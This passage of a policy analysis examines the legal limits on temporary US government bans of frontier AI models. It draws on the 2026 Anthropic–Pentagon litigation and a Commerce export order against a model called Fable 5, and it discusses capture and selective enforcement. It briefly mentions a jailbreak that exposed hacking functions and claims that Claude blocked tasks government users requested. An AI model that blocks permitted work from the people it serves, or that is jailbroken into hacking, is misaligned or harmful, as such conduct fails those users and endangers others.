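Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That statute lets officials delay notice when national security urgently requires it. The majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and then given it a fair chance to respond. It also found good evidence of a risk, since Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked tasks that government users requested.

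The disagreement may not last. In April, the same three judges had called what counts as urgent a "novel and difficult" question, according to their order in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

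In both cases, the government acted mostly as a customer. A ban on selling a model to the public would harm the developer more, which would strengthen the developer's claim to a hearing. But the government may also need to act faster against a hacking function that anyone can use than against a model that the Pentagon tests before each deployment. Advance notice could be dangerous, because a developer that expected a ban could publish the weights first.

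A court would probably let a regulator issue an order before hearing from the developer if the regulator sent its evidence with the order and heard the developer within days. The Fable 5 order would have been harder to defend because officials spent that morning talking to Anthropic and had time to show it their evidence.

### Old laws and new models

A ban that the statute doesn't authorise is unlawful even if the agency followed a fair procedure. For 40 years, American judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though an agency's view can still persuade them and Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion.

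Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress to make a decision of great economic or political importance. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) is the leading case, but a 2021 dispute over evictions is closer to a temporary AI ban. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had temporarily banned many evictions during the pandemic, relying on a 1944 law that mentioned measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. The last version of the ban was meant to last only two months. The Supreme Court still let a ruling against it take effect, so a short time limit doesn't make up for weak legal authority.

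These rulings put any attempt to extend an old law to AI at legal risk. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues surveyed the laws that might apply in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), two years before the Fable 5 order. They correctly expected the government to make more use of export rules. They also considered a 1934 communications law that might let a president shut down computers in a national emergency, but thought officials were unlikely to use it. They concluded that existing laws could not support full oversight of frontier models.

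Rozenshtein considered export law an at least plausible basis for the Fable 5 order, while Harvard Law Review called it a strained fit. Other legal bases look no better. Sanctions law already covers some cloud services, but it forbids controls on "informational materials", and Legion argued in its complaint that this protects Fable 5 and its answers. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the same sanctions law did not authorise President Trump's tariffs, although the justices in the majority disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine to reach that result.

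The government would have two good replies in an export case. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on court review, so a challenger must generally show that officials clearly exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

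The written record would still matter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the Fable 5 order and that the law did not require them to. Even if Kessler was right about the law, the lack of outside review would have left Commerce with less evidence to show a judge.

A new statute that named AI models and described the harm would avoid most of these problems, though a court might still have to decide its scope, as in the Cigno case.

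### Models as speech

A developer could also argue that the First Amendment protects its model. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that a cryptographer's source code was speech and that officials could not require an export licence before publication under rules that set no firm deadline for a decision and allowed no court review. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the ruling. The government then relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a precedent. In 2001, another appeals court accepted that code for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a judge's ban on publishing it because the ban targeted what the code did.

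Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code because people can't read them. Developers can reply that training involves choices about values. The D.C. Circuit described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution. Users also read a model's answers, and they have a right to receive information.

Recent rulings partly support each side. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not ready to call a chatbot's output speech, but let the company assert its users' right to receive it. In a February 2026 case about files for 3D-printed guns, a federal appeals court held that code is not automatically speech and that judges must look at how people use it. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that could shut down TikTok, which 170 million Americans used. The Court assumed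 that the law affected speech, but accepted the government's concern about China collecting users' data.

A ban on autonomous hacking would probably survive, because it restricts what a model does on a network without affecting its other answers. A ban on the whole model would be more vulnerable because it would also stop essays, legal research and political argument. A ban on publishing weights would be the most vulnerable, since judges are especially suspicious of orders that forbid publication in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time. An AI law could similarly require the regulator to ask a judge within days to confirm a ban on releasing weights.

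A ban on a dangerous function can also fail if officials impose it to punish a company for its opinions. Lin found that the Pentagon had done this to Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit disagreed and held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

### Compensation for a temporary loss

The US government must pay when it takes private property for public use, and a severe regulation can count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners demanded payment because planners had stopped them from building near Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The Supreme Court held that a temporary ban isn't automatically a taking, and that judges must consider its economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. It added that a ban of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

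The owners lost partly because their land would recover its value when the ban ended. A frontier model's value doesn't recover in the same way. If a model leads its competitors for six months, a 60-day ban uses up a third of that time. A developer could fairly argue that a one-year guideline is far too long for AI.

The government would probably still defeat a claim over a short ban on a dangerous function. Owners of commercial products should expect more regulation than landowners do, and the developer could keep selling the model's other functions. The developer would have a much better case against a long ban on a whole model that later proved safe.

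Customers are unlikely to win compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company lost a valuable contract to buy steel because the government had requisitioned the manufacturer's output. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A customer such as Legion would be in a similar position.

### Bans that end before a judgment

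Anthropic's case in the D.C. Circuit shows how slow even fast litigation is. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the company sued on 9 March and that the court agreed to speed up the case. If Anthropic had instead been challenging a 60-day ban that began that day, the case would have gone like this:

| Day | Event in court | State of a 60-day ban |
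|---|---|---|
| 30 | Judges refuse to suspend the exclusion | Half over |
| 71 | Lawyers argue the case | Ended 11 days earlier |
| 200 | Judges rule | Ended 140 days earlier |

For a short ban, the only ruling that matters is usually the first one, on whether to suspend the ban while the case continues. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) blocked the Pentagon's measures after 17 days. The D.C. Circuit refused to do so after 30 days, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war. Judges have to make such decisions on the evidence available in the first weeks, so a regulator has a practical reason to write down its case before it acts.

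American courts normally dismiss a case as moot once they can no longer do anything for the person who sued. In 2017, the Supreme Court agreed to review President Trump's 90-day ban on travellers from six countries. The ban expired shortly before the scheduled hearing, so the justices vacated the lower court's ruling against the ban and ordered the case dismissed.

An exception lets courts decide a case after a ban has expired if the dispute is "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The ban must be too short for a court to finish reviewing it, and the same party must reasonably expect to face the same action again. A 60-day AI ban easily meets the first condition, since the Supreme Court held in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016) that even two years could be too short. The second condition is harder to meet, because the government would argue that any future order would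 concern a different model and a different fault. Anthropic could answer that it keeps releasing more capable models and that officials could use the same letter each time. A customer would struggle more, because it would also have to show that it was likely to depend on the next restricted model.

Officials who lift a ban early face a stricter test for getting a lawsuit over it dismissed. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had removed a man from its No Fly List during his lawsuit. The Supreme Court let the case continue because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back for the same reasons. Legion might have used this argument if it had continued its case after the government lifted the Fable 5 order. An end date protects a developer, but it also makes a ruling less likely because an order that expires is harder to challenge.

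Congress could let courts review a ban after it ends by allowing developers to sue the government for a token sum. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a case can continue after the violation is over if the plaintiff claims nominal damages, which can be as little as one dollar. A court could then examine the evidence for the ban without delaying any emergency order. Congress would have to permit such claims expressly, because people can sue the federal government for damages only with its consent.

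Some developers would still not sue over a short ban, even if the evidence for it was poor. Legal fees are a minor expense for a large AI company, but angering the officials who will assess its next model could do far more harm. A victory months after a 60-day ban would rarely be worth that risk. Anthropic sued over its open-ended exclusion from defence work, which threatened hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, but negotiated over Fable 5.

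### When an order fails but the power survives

A court can strike down one order and leave the power behind it intact, or uphold a power without examining any order.

| Case | The order | The power |
|---|---|---|
| Euphoria, 1991 | Survived | Survived |
| Short selling, 2014 | Not at issue | Survived |
| Horse trainer, 1979 | Failed | Survived, but needed faster hearings |
| Evictions, 2021 | Failed | Did not cover evictions |
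| Anthropic, California | Failed | Survived |
| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit | Survived, with a rehearing request pending | Survived |

The phenformin suspension of 1977 survived only a preliminary challenge, and the Australian credit order had already expired when Cigno lost its appeal.

The powers that survived in court generally had a specific trigger, and specificity matters for individual orders too. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them like hardware. But that is true of every developer's models, so it can't justify singling out one company.

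A written record helps most when officials prepare it before acting. The Pentagon wrote its four-page memorandum after two of the three measures Lin reviewed had been taken, which made it look like an excuse. Narrow scope limits what the government can lose. Just Security points out that Lin's earlier injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and blocked only the wider punishment. Courts have been less consistent about requiring prompt review. The drug law survived even though it could delay review for 18 months, but New York's suspension failed because the trainer might not have received a decision within 15 days.

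A court's reason for striking down an order affects whether the government can issue similar orders later. If a judge had found too little evidence against Fable 5, Commerce could have gathered more and tried again. But a ruling that using a model over the internet isn't an export could have stopped Commerce from restricting access to any hosted model this way. The government therefore had good reason to settle before a court decided that question.

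## Capture, favouritism and political misuse

The Pentagon case is one of the few in which judges have examined why officials acted against an AI company. Motive matters because temporary bans can be misused. The industry can block a ban that the public needs, or a company can prompt an unnecessary ban against a rival. Officials can use a ban to punish a company or win concessions from it. A ban can also stay in place after the danger has passed because someone profits from it.

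### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it mainly benefits them. An established firm might welcome a licensing rule because it keeps newcomers out. Stigler's article became identified with the phrase "regulatory capture", but he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. According to ProMarket, Stigler overclaimed.

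In 1987, the law professor Fred McChesney described the opposite relationship, in which politicians threaten an industry with costly rules and then accept favours for not imposing them. A successful threat leaves no rule behind, so counting a government's restrictions won't reveal this kind of abuse.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a demanding standard for proving capture, which evidence that a company benefited does not meet by itself. An accuser has to say what policy would have served the public, show that the actual policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and worked for this shift.

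| Risk | Where it enters | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry blocks a needed ban | Trigger | Credible warnings that officials left unanswered, especially about large developers |
| A rival prompts a ban | Trigger and target | The rival's financial interests, and whether anyone ran the same test on its models |
| Officials punish a company or extract concessions | Target and exit | Hostile statements, no order against equal models, or conditions unrelated to the danger |
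| Someone profits from a lasting ban | Renewal and exit | Lobbying for renewal, or renewal without a new test |

A blocked ban is the hardest of these abuses to detect, because regulators usually don't document a decision not to act. An AI law could require the regulator to record every credible warning and how it responded.

### Pressure to do too little

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts, whose main fear was that industry influence would lead to no rules, weak rules or rules with the wrong priorities. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials consider. The interviews don't measure how often industry influence has these effects.

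The history of the June executive order fits this fear. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that President Trump delayed an order creating a voluntary reporting system, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. A few weeks later, he signed a slimmer version that ruled out mandatory licensing.

But according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), David Sacks, the president's adviser, kept the scheme voluntary to avoid "regulatory capture" by the biggest AI companies. In October 2025, Sacks had accused Anthropic of pursuing such capture through "fear-mongering", as Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI*.

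Critics can therefore blame capture for both strict and weak rules. To show that capture explains the weaker order, they would need evidence that developers sought the change and that it harmed the public. The weaker order also didn't prevent a ban. Officials imposed one under export law, without the safeguards that a purpose-built power could have included.

### The supply chain designation

The fullest public record of officials acting against an AI company comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon had earlier given Anthropic top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 had awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

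On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of its models. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it. Both threats were ways to obtain a contract term, much as McChesney's theory would predict.

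Trump announced the government-wide ban about an hour before the deadline, calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" when he announced the ban on contractors. Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum justifying it told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

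Judge Rita Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The law required them to find that no milder measure was reasonably available, but they didn't discuss any in their record.

The D.C. Circuit accepted the government's explanation when it reviewed the designation under another statute. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing authorised tasks. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. These concerns are a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but not for making contractors stop using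 Claude in work unrelated to the military.

The D.C. Circuit docket lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, although their employers could have gained from Anthropic's exclusion. Four technology industry associations jointly filed another. This support suggests that others in the industry saw the designation as a threat to more than one company.

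### The case that the June order was selective

Anthropic was still suing the Pentagon when Commerce issued the Fable 5 order. Hegseth celebrated the restriction. Rozenshtein quotes him saying that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon was right to have removed Anthropic.

Other officials made the dispute sound personal. One told Axios, "They screwed us" (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that, if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be a change of attitude so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", which a developer can't test for. Officials also resented Anthropic for enlisting a cybersecurity expert they considered a "radical Democrat". This happened after the shutdown, so it can't have caused the order, but it could have affected the talks about ending it.

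The warning also raised suspicion because it came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied its computing power, but also develops competing models. Amazon stood to lose money on its investment and perhaps gain customers for its own models. Deliberate sabotage seems unlikely, because Amazon told Anthropic about the problem first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that he was worried about every leading developer's models.

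At least five other companies called officials before the shutdown, according to Axios, which didn't name them. Calls from competitors would deserve more suspicion than Amazon's, and calls from banks or hospitals worried about attacks would deserve much less.

Kessler, the head of export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call," S&P Global reported. He said the government had assessed the risks itself, and he mentioned CAISI. If Commerce published that assessment with its date, outsiders could see whether officials completed it before they sent the letter.

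The best evidence of selective treatment is a report by The Information, relayed by Digital Today on 13 June, that the White House had no plan to extend the controls to comparable models. Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed similarly to Mythos on part of a cybersecurity benchmark.

### The government's reply

Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes him as saying that the administration "values Anthropic's technical capabilities". An official told Axios that other models didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration.

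Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had exposed, while the official compared the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic's comparison is the right one if the technique gave access to only a few minor functions, but the official's is better if the same technique might have unlocked the rest. Officials could have found out by trying the technique on harder tasks.

Some earlier events also support an innocent explanation. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including the South Korean telecommunications company whose suspected links to China worried officials. The White House had also been repairing relations with Anthropic that spring,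 which doesn't fit a continuous campaign against the company.

The staged release of GPT-5.6 is good evidence that officials were worried about more than one developer. RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Still, OpenAI only had to delay a wider launch, whereas Anthropic lost a product that people were already using.

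Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports that Trump said on 19 June that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", but the controls continued for another 11 days. His remark is hard to reconcile with either account, because a president would be unlikely to say this if he were pursuing a grudge or facing an emergency.

Officials gave at least four reasons for the order, and each would justify a different restriction:

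- If Anthropic had refused to repair the jailbreak, the order should have ended once it installed a working filter.
- Suspected Chinese access to Mythos gave no reason to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic said that officials hadn't mentioned this concern in their talks about the jailbreak and export controls.
- If the government needed a few weeks to strengthen its own defences, it should have restricted every model with similar abilities for that period.
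- Anthropic's alleged failure to "honor" the June executive order was no basis for a ban, because the scheme was voluntary.

The first three could all have been true. But without a published finding, officials could move from one reason to another.

The evidence shows that officials treated Anthropic differently and that several of them disliked the company. It doesn't prove that they acted out of dislike, since people can dislike a company and still be right about its product. Lin could draw a conclusion about the Pentagon's motives because the government had to produce its records, but nobody has obtained comparable records for the June order.

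### Concessions and implied threats

There is better evidence that officials used the order to gain influence over future releases. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the route in the June executive order. That route was supposed to be voluntary. Officials may never need to use export law again if developers believe they would.

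AEI, a pro-market think tank, calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime" and describes Anthropic's commitments as "the terms of the surrender". Officials could defend early access to future models as a sensible precaution, but they should have asked every leading developer for it under a public rule.

The threat was especially effective because Anthropic was preparing to go public. Bove (2026) pointed out that investors would worry about the government switching off Anthropic's models again. A smaller developer raising its next round of funding would face the same problem with less money to survive it.

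### Similar worries from left and right

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, and the libertarian Cato Institute both see the administration's approach as de facto licensing. The Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* criticises officials for finalising the voluntary framework in August without publishing it. In one of its hypothetical examples, the government secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuses the Democrats. In another, a president blocks one developer's model but approves one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

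The Center nevertheless accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to consider a clear temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These protections would apply whichever law officials used, closing the gap the FRONTIER Act leaves for export controls.

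The Cato Institute is more sceptical of government approval in any form. It expects an AI regulator to punish politically unpopular companies and to be vulnerable to capture. But it considers the present arrangement worse in some respects than a formal system, because companies can't see the standards or appeal against decisions. It also objects that the claim about Fable 5 came from another private company and that the public learned of it through the press. Cato wants a law limited to significant risks, with published reasons and a right of appeal.

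Cato's comparison with medicines overstates how well formal procedures protect against political misuse. Cato says drug regulators must decide on technical grounds, but also that they could order extra reviews for political reasons. Formal procedures make such abuse easier to detect and challenge, but they can't prevent it.

### Who would profit from a longer ban

Officials have never had to renew a formal time-limited ban on a frontier model, so evidence about the risk of capture is indirect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and that other groups might be more likely to influence an AI regulator. Its examples include lawyers, media companies, and people working in education, health care and finance, whose incomes AI could threaten.

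If a regulator suspends a model's legal drafting functions because the model invents court cases, lawyers might support renewing the suspension because they have seen clients harmed, because the model was taking their work, or both. Economists call an alliance of sincere and self-interested supporters "bootleggers and Baptists", after the illegal sellers and religious campaigners who both benefited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The regulator can't separate the two groups, but it can test the model again. If the model no longer invents cases, the suspension should end regardless of who supports it.

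### Depending on developers for evidence

A regulator needs access to models, people who understand them and records of how customers use them. Developers control much of this. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that officials who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies for expertise, and those companies have a stake in the answer.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) gives little support to the common fear that industry can capture a regulator by overwhelming it with technical material, at least through public comments alone. It covers 2,664 public comments on 40 potential American AI regulations. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

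That is encouraging for a permanent rule, which normally goes through public consultation, but much less so for an emergency ban, where the important evidence may be a private test result or a phone call. Tran and colleagues counted citations in public documents and couldn't measure what companies told officials in meetings.

Developers may also stop sharing evidence that could lead to a ban. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns of this and recommends review thresholds that don't depend on what firms volunteer.

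The incentive is easy to calculate. Let *C* be the cost of a ban to the developer, *r* the chance that reporting a fault leads to one, and *d* the chance that an outsider discovers a fault the developer has hidden. Let *F* be the fine for hiding it. If discovery always leads to a ban and a fine, reporting is cheaper only if

*r* × *C* < *d* × (*C* + *F*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is $100 million, *r* is one half and *d* is one fifth. Reporting costs the developer $50 million on average, so hiding the fault is cheaper unless the fine exceeds $150 million. If better outside testing doubled the chance of discovery to two fifths, a fine above $25 million would be enough. Such testing would also give the regulator its own evidence. The regulator could also lower *r* by giving a developer that reports promptly a short period to repair the fault, if the danger allows it.

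### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Publishing findings has the best support. In the Pentagon case, Lin could compare the government's stated reasons with the dates of its documents and its emails to Anthropic. Just Security argued in June that Commerce could end speculation about its motives by explaining the threat, the repairs needed and whether other models faced the same restrictions. Publication isn't sufficient, though, because agencies can write reasons mainly to defend themselves in court. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

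Legislatures and ministers have also let temporary measures end when they, rather than the issuer, decided on renewal. But requiring someone else to approve renewal does not address misuse during the first period. The controls on Fable 5 ended before most renewal rules would have applied.

A rule of equal treatment would make it harder to single out one company, but nobody has tried it in a ban on frontier models. The law would have to state the rule expressly, because courts may not read it in. In the phenformin case, the judge rejected a complaint that equally dangerous drugs had stayed on sale. The regulator should also publish its capability test before a warning arrives. Otherwise officials could look at the scores and set the threshold just below the score of the model they wanted to ban.

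The case for a separate evaluator rests mostly on reasoning. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers thought well of the original safeguards. If that is right, the Atlantic Council's plan to require a written finding from CAISI might have prevented the June order. But CAISI and the export office belong to the Commerce Department, so the same secretary could pressure both. The Atlantic Council also notes that CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI work and more technical expertise in government, which would make a separate evaluator more credible.

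Disclosing who supplied the evidence would help outsiders spot a rival's influence, though there is little evidence that disclosure changes decisions. Tran and colleagues could connect commenters with their sources because American agencies must publish most comments, but there is no such public record of emergency warnings. To protect whistleblowers, a regulator could withhold the source's name but publish the source's relevant interests, for example that the warning came from a company that invests in the developer and competes with it.

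The evidence on cooling-off rules, which delay officials from joining companies they have regulated, is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at America's securities regulator who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps to demonstrate their skill. An AI regulator would have to recruit from a small group of specialists, and a long ban on returning to industry could deter many. A shorter ban, combined with a rule that staff cannot work on cases involving a recent or prospective employer, would deter fewer.
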